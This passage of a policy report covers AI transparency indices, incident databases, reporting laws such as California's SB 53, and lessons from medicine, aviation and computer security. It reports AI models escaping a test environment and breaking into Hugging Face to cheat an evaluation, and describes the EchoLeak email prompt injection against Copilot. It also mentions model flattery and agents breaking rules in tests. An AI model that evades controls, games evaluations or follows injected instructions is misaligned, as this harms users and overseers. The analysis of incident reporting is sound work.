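The best-known measure of companies' openness has fallen too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, models and users. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

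The 17-point fall isn't based on a like-for-like comparison, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added companies. Every company also submitted its own report in 2024, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves. But some reversals were real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing and energy it used in training. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

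Other scorecards give different results. *MÖVE* (2026) scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act, and they averaged 64.1%. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine companies on what they disclose after a model is in use, and they averaged 44.4%. There, OpenAI came first and Meta last, so OpenAI's low rank among the six companies in Wan's index doesn't mean it is secretive about everything. These averages depend on the questions used, which are worth checking before quoting a figure.

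A system card published after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch. Anthropic published one with Fable 5.2. But in spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. These few cases can't show how common such gaps are.

### Arguments about openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that the effects of openness depend on what developers share. Sharing research and code is mostly good in the short run because useful work spreads faster. In the long run, it could let rivals catch up so quickly that a leading developer would lose its lead by adopting any safety measure that takes time or reduces performance. A developer four months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and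 still lead, but not if rivals can copy everything in two weeks. Bostrom was much more favourable to openness about safety techniques and goals.

This is a good argument against sharing everything, but secrecy hasn't given the leading companies much of a lead. They keep their weights private, and open models are only about four months behind, though the gap might be smaller if they released them. A lead improves safety only if the company uses it for that purpose, and the more secretive a company is, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether it does.

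In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They noted that both sides in the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps because the software's maker can fix it in weeks and send the fix to everyone. AI misuse, however, tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit that a software update can't change.

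Zhang would warn the public. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information too. Detection programs also offer only partial protection, because attackers can use them to practice evading detection. After the Grover team filtered out the fake articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. If every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes, so each should ask what rule they would want everyone to follow. This argument is persuasive for a field that can coordinate, but less so when a rival in another country has already released an equivalent model. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as faster science and public oversight. They say their analysis should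 be only one part of a decision, so publishing a paper may still be right even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the best-known case for judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists. They recommend six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
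2. Work out how much risk exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Under step four, a chatbot that explains a virus in the same detail as Wikipedia adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in finding software flaws but considerable risk in making fake sexual images of real people. People could already do this with Photoshop, but open image generators made it easy for those with no skill, and many run on a laptop or phone. Several of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, so it is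 to their credit that they reported this plainly.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an incomplete study isn't evidence that a model is safe, and that their method can't find dangers nobody has thought of or weigh risks against benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because people can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. The judgement about software flaws is also harder to defend now that both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest cybersecurity models.

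Each release raises the baseline for judging the next. One reason OpenAI gave for releasing the full GPT-2 model was that its text was only slightly more credible than that of the version OpenAI had released in August, a difference of 0.19 points. The difference from the May version was 0.84 points. Several releases can each add little risk but a lot together, so developers should also compare a new model with what existed before the series began.

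### Safety or competition

A company that keeps its weights private stops criminals from removing the safeguards, but it also stops rivals from selling the model. The decision therefore doesn't show whether the motive was safety or profit. Cases in which the safer choice is less profitable are more informative.

GPT-2 supports the safety explanation, at least for 2019, because OpenAI eventually released the full model. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos also supports it to some extent, since the company turns away customers who might pay. But Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially secretive about training data and computing, and the secrecy about data is evidence against the safety explanation. A description of the data would be of little use to a criminal, but it could help a competitor or a copyright lawyer, and Anthropic has already settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.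 Open-weight developers often don't disclose their data either, and safety is unlikely to be the reason, since they have already released the model.

Customers also seem to matter. The three companies with the highest scores in Wan's index sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. Safety was probably a real reason for the first restrictions on weights, and it still is for models with dangerous abilities. But commercial interests better explain why companies keep so much else secret.

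Public access to safety findings has not narrowed as much as access to code and models. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in general but make sharing safety research more important. Companies now publish far more about risk than they did in 2019, when a short model card for GPT-2 was a novelty. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose some results on both abilities and risks. But they often leave out details needed to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders test a model before release. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws are increasingly moving disclosures into private channels.

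DeepSeek reveals little about how it made its models, but anyone with enough computing power can download one and test it for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic publishes a long system card for Fable, but an outside researcher who doubts one of its results can test only the version Anthropic offers, on Anthropic's terms.

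## Incident records: what is reported when deployed AI fails

Outside researchers who can't freely test a model could still learn from its failures in use if someone reported them. Machine learning researchers have had little practice reporting failures, because they seldom publish even their own failed experiments.

### Failed experiments

Florian Karl and three colleagues define negative results in their 2024 paper *Position*. A paper on a new method usually tests the null hypothesis that the method does not predict significantly better than existing ones, and the result is negative if the experiments can't reject it. The definition also covers established methods that do worse than expected.

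Failures of established methods are easier to publish, and some have been very influential. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues analysed why a type of network used for sequences, such as speech, had trouble learning from distant parts of them. Three years later, other researchers published a design that dealt with the problem. Researchers also found that tiny changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it, and many others have since worked on making networks more reliable.

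A negative result does not prove that a method is useless. Suppose a new method is truly 91% accurate and the old one 90%, and a researcher tests both on 1,000 examples. Chance alone moves each measured score by about one percentage point, so the test could easily miss the improvement. A negative result may also come from a badly set up experiment. Karl and colleagues argue that a small success can likewise come from lucky tuning or a convenient choice of dataset, so reviewers should check both kinds of paper equally carefully.

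Karl and colleagues think reviewers are partly why failures go unpublished. Conferences ask reviewers to judge novelty and significance, which are hard to measure, so reviewers use a better score as a substitute. Researchers who must publish regularly then avoid projects that might fail, and when a project fails anyway, they drop it and other groups repeat it. Karl and colleagues also cite an economic model in which competing researchers prefer to publish failures only when the competition is not too fierce, because in a winner-takes-all race a researcher gains when rivals waste time on the same failed approach.

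As of 2024, there were a few places to publish negative results. The workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS was still active, and language researchers had their own workshop. An online journal for negative results had become inactive, and a journal's 2011 special issue had no successor. A 2022 contest on counting animals in series of wildlife camera photographs encouraged entrants to describe what hadn't worked. Karl and colleagues like this idea because contest winners are already sure of publication and have nothing to lose by admitting failures.

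When a product fails and nobody reports it, the same harm can happen to someone else. The people who know about such failures are usually users or company staff rather than people who write research papers.

### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of incident records, covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Users submit reports, which are mostly news articles, and editors approve them and match each one to an incident by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the database, or nearly five reports per incident. A count of reports instead of incidents therefore partly measures press coverage.

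In one entry, a robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The entry's description doesn't include the cause of the puncture, which could have been a faulty model, a badly placed can or a mechanical fault unrelated to AI.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that searches reputable news outlets. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that such collections use. The OECD counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harms. A third collection, AIAAIC, requires that an event "becomes public", which excludes anything a company keeps to itself.

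Incident records contain few near misses, even when the definition of an incident includes them, because a chatbot's dangerous answer rarely makes the news if the user ignored it. Older high-risk industries collect near misses routinely, as NASA does for aviation, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. Companies also can't rely on software to notice every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

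The AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard that ranks the people who submit reports. This probably improves coverage, but the number of entries then depends partly on how keen the volunteers are.

A single well-documented case in these collections is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen, and developers can check whether their own products have the same weakness. The collections are much less useful for measuring how common failures are.

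### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

To calculate a failure rate, a researcher has to divide the number of harmful events by the number of times people used the system. News-based collections don't record total use, and they include only the harmful events that somebody noticed and wrote about. Here is an invented example covering three years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
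| Uses | 100 million | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Harmful events per million uses | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Entries in the database | 10 | 100 | 50 |

In year 2 each use becomes half as dangerous, but the total number of harmful events rises fivefold and the number of entries rises tenfold. In year 3 the harmful events double, but the entries fall by half because journalists lose interest. A newspaper chart of the entries would make AI appear to get much worse and then improve, when the danger per use actually fell in year 2 and rose in year 3.

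Companies could supply the number of uses. The share of harmful events that reach the database is harder to estimate, because someone would have to find such events independently, perhaps by surveying users or searching hospital records, and then check how many the database already included.

### What an investigator needs

Some incidents involve AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from accident investigation in other industries and divide causes into three kinds. A cause can lie in the system itself, including its training data and standing instructions; in the situation, such as a vague request or a web page containing hostile instructions; or in the agent's own mistakes, such as overlooking a warning. An incident can have all three kinds of cause, and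 each suggests a different repair.

To find the causes, an investigator would need:

- activity logs, which record what the user asked, what the agent read, the reasoning it wrote down and what it did
- documents on the exact version of the system and recent changes to it, and sometimes access to the model so that the investigator can recreate the event
- details of the tools, including what they allowed the agent to do and any errors they produced

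The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor contain none of this. Ezell and colleagues show why the omission matters with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

The public notices describe the attack but don't explain why Copilot followed the hidden instructions. It may have mistaken them for a request from the user, in which case developers might label outside text more clearly. Or it may have distinguished the two and followed the instructions anyway, in which case clearer labels wouldn't help much. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right or whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

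Even a cooperative company may no longer have the logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. It had agreed with some customers to keep nothing. If a customer discovered after two months that an agent had mishandled an account, the evidence might be gone. Longer storage would help investigators but would also expose more private conversations to theft or misuse. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer where agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

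Logs have limits too, because the reasoning that a model writes down doesn't always match the process that produced its answer.

### Questions nobody has settled

Sidhu and colleagues list unsolved problems at every stage of handling incidents, including these:

- **Definition.** Where does a near miss end and an incident begin? If one model harms many people in the same way, is that one incident or many?
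- **Classification.** How can categories keep up with new technology without making old records impossible to compare with new ones?
- **Monitoring.** Who should watch for incidents when the signs are spread among a developer, a cloud provider and the maker of an app? How sensitive can alarms be before staff start to ignore them?
- **Reporting.** Should a report explain the cause, or only tell the authorities that something needs investigating?
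- **Analysis.** Can forecasting methods from other industries predict kinds of failure that haven't happened before?

Incident totals depend heavily on how repeated harm is counted. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users could be one incident, or one for each user it harmed. Most news-based collections would probably count it once, giving it the same weight as a robot puncturing a can.

The choice of categories is less urgent. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes, which Sidhu and colleagues think can be useful because the schemes answer different questions. But nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so a count of privacy incidents, for example, depends on which entries somebody has labelled.

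### Legal duties to report

Governments can demand information that database editors can only request. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for, argued for a reporting system. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues reasoned that even perfectly designed safety rules can't prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators could act on much of the information reported.

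Later that year California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
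3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the fourth covers events that haven't yet hurt anyone. The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of harms but not near misses. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined an incident by a much larger scale of harm (at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage), but legislators later adopted California's definition.

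| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | The four kinds of event above | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | The same events as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 72 hours |
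| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; urgent reports go to law enforcement or another suitable authority | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for the largest general-purpose models | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary | The Act's reporting article requires no publication | A yearly report |
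| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force for the largest general-purpose models since August 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's deadlines in the table come from the article on high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices. A separate code of practice covers the largest general-purpose models. Under a 2025 draft that Ezell and colleagues quote, companies were to report the "chain of events" and analyse the root cause, but the draft didn't specify how to do the analysis or what information to use. The European Commission has since published reporting templates in which companies provide fairly little about causes at first and give the full explanation in a final report, which is sensible when a company has only two days for the first report.

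*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a web page from California's Office of Emergency Services, invites developers to confidentially submit incident reports and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The California Legislature exempted these documents from the state's public records law. It also allowed the office to recognise equally strict federal reporting rules, even if those rules don't require companies to report to California. That could spare companies duplicate paperwork but leave the state with less information.

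The yearly summary will contain only anonymous, combined information. California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and lists no report yet, so there is still no official summary of what developers reported in the law's first year.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through message boards, without human involvement.

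California said that the event didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's wording suggests this was because no deaths or injuries were reported, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

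The break-in also happened before deployment, so a reporting system limited to products in public use would have missed it, however low its threshold for harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks stricter rules could also help OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors. OpenAI could be motivated by both safety and competition, and the proposal would close the gap in either case.

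California now seems to agree that the law is too narrow. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown. It referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms. Developers don't have to follow the recommendations yet.

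CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents among other things. The agency can subpoena records that no reporting law covers, including records of near misses. But a subpoena applies only to the companies that receive one, and the agency may never publish what it learns.

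### Why so few failures are reported

Fear of liability is an obvious explanation. Ezell and colleagues point out that companies don't know what legal trouble they might create by recording and sharing details of an incident. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming poor safeguards for the Hugging Face break-in (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The suit is about the safeguards, not the disclosure, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the event secret when another company was the victim. Still, the suit may discourage a company from reporting a failure nobody else has noticed. Confidential reporting offers limited reassurance, since the attorney general also enforces SB 53.

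The evidence is clearer for the lack of an agreed definition. OpenAI was willing to disclose the break-in publicly, but the law still didn't require a report, and better attitudes inside the company would not have changed that.

The lack of anywhere to report incidents was a good explanation until recently. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues found no secure system for sharing detailed incident data between organisations. California has since opened a confidential channel that the public can also use. Users elsewhere mostly depend on the companies' own channels, and Sidhu and colleagues found that only six of 11 developers' published safety policies explicitly described a channel for reporting problems. The other five may have one that their policies don't mention.

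Research habits probably explain less about individual disclosure decisions, which are likely to depend more on a company's lawyers and executives than on its scientists. Those lawyers and executives would be cautious even if machine learning journals routinely published failed experiments. The habits may have mattered more in delaying the creation of reporting systems. A field whose failures rarely hurt anyone had little reason to build them, and in 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

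Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to put SB 53 into practice, describe the law as a way to gather evidence for future policy and say that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If the January summary lists only two or three, serious incidents may be rare, the definition may have excluded most of them, or companies may not have reported them. The most informative result would be a report of an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed, because the company would have had to overcome both fear and habit to volunteer it. An anonymous summary may not show whether any incident was of this kind.

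## Comparative history: how medicine, aviation and computer security changed their habits

Medicine, aviation and computer security each had to get people to disclose failures they would rather keep quiet. They did so in different ways, and each left a record of the old habit, the new rule and at least some of the results.

### Medicine: choosing the main result in advance

Clinical trials assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group at random, then see which group does better. Researchers usually measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Before about 2000, American researchers could often look at all of them before deciding which one to present as the main result. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance of at least one such result is

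1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

Picking the outcome afterwards is much like entering ten models on a leaderboard and publishing only the top score.

Trial registration makes this harder. Researchers have to name their primary outcome, the one that decides whether the treatment worked, in a public register. A 1997 US law created the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious diseases. Many major journals later refused to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance, which gave researchers a strong reason to comply.

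*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares trial results from before and after the change. It covers 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Nearly all trials of this size get published, so few failures should be missing. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated the results in a uniform way and counted a trial as positive only if its primary outcome showed a significant benefit.

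| Primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

A drop from 57% to 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so any other change around 2000 could also explain the drop.

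Some of the other explanations for the drop in positive results don't fit the evidence. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about the same share of both groups tested a treatment against a placebo (60% and 64%). Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. The earlier trials more often measured things like blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to change than death rates. But in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, positive results also fell among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

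The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main result afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported success.

Other explanations are possible. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes further. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. And 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law, so registration can't have influenced their original design, although it could have limited what the researchers reported at the end.

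Large trials often fail to show a significant benefit in any case. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably caused part of the fall in positive results among the heart trials, but nobody can say how much, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have shown that it was the cause.

Disappointing results can still be very useful. One of the later trials found that a hormone combination many women took after menopause did harm. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis that put the return on that research at about $140 per dollar spent.

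### Aviation: reporting to someone who can't punish

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. AOPA, an American pilots' association, identifies the airline as United and says it also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

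The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union explained that the FAA could not be the one to receive them, because it could suspend the licence of a pilot who admitted a mistake. NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001) says that the FAA recognised this problem and asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme instead.

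NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and at first received about 400 reports a month. The FAA had received almost none the year before, when the industry and its dangers were the same, which is good evidence that people care who reads their reports. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA also agreed to provide incentives for reporting to NASA.

The main incentive is limited immunity. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to fine people or suspend their certificates for breaking a rule if they meet these conditions:

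- They broke the rule by accident.
- The event was not a crime or an accident, and did not reveal that they were unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years.
- They sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The FAA can still investigate and record a violation if it learns of the event in some other way. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps this strip and returns it without keeping a copy, and the pilot can later show it to the FAA to prove they filed a report. NASA removes identifying details from the rest of the form, but passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

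By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half from airline and air taxi pilots, and NASA issued 36 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. The fixes can be simple. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, after which the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

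As with the AI incident databases, the number of reports can't show how safe flying is. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the 39% drop doesn't show that pilots had become more careful. The FAA warns against using the reports to measure trends, because many events go unreported and NASA doesn't investigate most of the ones it hears about. The reports can also be inaccurate, since even experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. NASA calls the number of accidents the reporting system has prevented "unknowable". The reports are useful for finding hazards that someone can then examine properly.

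Fifty years after the Dulles crash, the aviation industry had become much better at collecting warnings, but the regulator could still fail to act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters there but neither analysed it sufficiently nor acted in time. FlightGlobal reported that the investigators had counted 15,214 such encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 13 a day, in a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have consulted at any time.

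### Computer security: from the Morris worm to shared lists of flaws

Computer security is the closest parallel to AI, because computing researchers had to deal with harm that one of their own had caused. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. Within hours it had infected up to 6,000 computers, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. That was as much as a tenth of the internet at the time. The copies used up the machines' resources and disrupted most major US research centres.

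University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, and it did no permanent damage. GAO thought a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

Nobody established at the time that the worm was an experiment that went wrong, though people often describe it that way. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* reported that Morris refused to speak to Cornell's investigators, who could only speculate about his motive. They called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*).

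The old habit was to leave security to each site and trust users to behave. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) blamed weak security at individual sites and the lack of any central point of responsibility. Within days of the attack, the Defense Department arranged for an emergency response team in Pittsburgh, sponsored by DARPA, which was also running its speech recognition contests at the time. Prosecutors charged Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law, and a jury convicted him in 1990. He was sentenced to a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service.

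Researchers then spent years arguing over what to do when they found a flaw in someone's software. If they published it immediately, they warned users but also helped attackers. If they told only the software's maker, the maker could ignore them. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker, sometimes through a response team.
2. The maker gets a limited time to fix it, often 45 or 90 days.
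3. The researcher publishes the flaw, in many cases even if the maker hasn't fixed it.

The deadline is the main pressure on a company to act, since one that delays will have to explain itself in public. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, began a shared list called CVE, which gives each publicly known flaw its own number so that two companies can check whether they are discussing the same problem. Developers of AI safety benchmarks often can't check whether their "safety scores" refer to the same problem.

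It is hard to measure how much safer this made anyone, because the list of known flaws grows both when programmers make more mistakes and when researchers search harder. A fix also helps only the people who install it. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals by using a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

Some AI failures already fit this system well, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Others fit badly because they have no simple fix. A company can't remove a model's tendency to flatter people by correcting one line of code, and retraining the model may introduce new faults. A 90-day deadline is also designed for faults that can be fixed in that time.

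### High-reliability methods and empty ritual

Some reformers want AI companies to copy the whole way high-reliability organisations work, instead of adopting a single rule. These organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their staff treat small errors as warnings of bigger ones, rehearse for emergencies, and let whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, regardless of rank.

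The February 2026 essay *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI* argues that such methods depend on knowing what a system should do. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever people can.) The writer, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, used to work alongside engineers building missile guidance systems and a sensor for a solar probe. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do, such as measure a quantity at fixed intervals while keeping noise within a set limit. Nobody could write a similar specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. In 1994 even Jeff Bezos couldn't have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet.

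The writer doesn't conclude that AI can do without these methods. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, and a very capable AI would likewise have to behave well the first time it had a real chance to seize power. Engineers can achieve this only if they understand a system well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they can't test. The essay says that AI researchers are nowhere near that level of understanding.

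Readers of the essay had some good replies. One noted that companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should respond to requests for medical advice or help with bioweapons. Another pointed out that engineers can specify what must not happen without specifying everything else, as they do in STPA, a hazard analysis method that researchers have tried on medical AI. A third suggested making AI reliable at narrow tasks first. The essay's writer answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain.

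The objection is strongest for an AI that can do anything, and much weaker for a program that reads scans in one hospital. Most current products fall between the two. A coding agent has no complete specification, but its maker can write down that it must not delete another team's files. Getting the agent to follow the rule is harder, and the agents in Gray Swan's tests often broke such rules.

Procedures can also turn into box-ticking. *Safety culture for AI is important* warns that this happens to most safety measures when people don't care about safety, and gives the example of car companies that cheated on emissions tests. ICML's ready-made impact statement is an example from machine learning. An AI company could likewise fill in an aircraft maker's checklists without caring about safety, and might feel safer as a result.

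Reporting without blame should transfer better, because it requires much less understanding of why failures happen. The United crew in 1974 only had to notice that they had nearly hit a mountain, not explain why pilots misread instructions. NASA now runs a similar system for railways, and lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields that have built their own. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* credits the aviation system with providing safety information that other sources don't. But the method's spread shows only that people found it attractive and possible to set up, not that accidents fell in those fields.

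### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Researchers have studied the analogy between AI and nuclear technology more systematically than most other analogies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, which is hard to detect, and that private companies build it for many purposes. Governments also agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

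Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries behind in AI may also reject rules that lock in another country's lead.

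The differences can be informative too. Several of the works propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. Comparing the two shows where the controls would fail. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and controlling them does much less to stop a model from spreading once somebody publishes its weights.

This is a fair defence of making comparisons, but it doesn't show that any particular borrowed rule would work. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or didn't engage closely with a nuclear case, so the sample probably favours people who found the comparison useful. The works on domestic safety rules were the most optimistic, and they drew on aviation and medicine as well as nuclear power. One recommends that AI companies decide in advance which events they will report. That would have helped with the Hugging Face break-in,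 which fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident.

People study medicine, aviation and computer security because these fields changed, so choosing them introduces a similar bias. A fair test would include fields that suffered a disaster and carried on as before, which are less likely to have a famous reform that draws attention to them.

### Which of the conditions AI has

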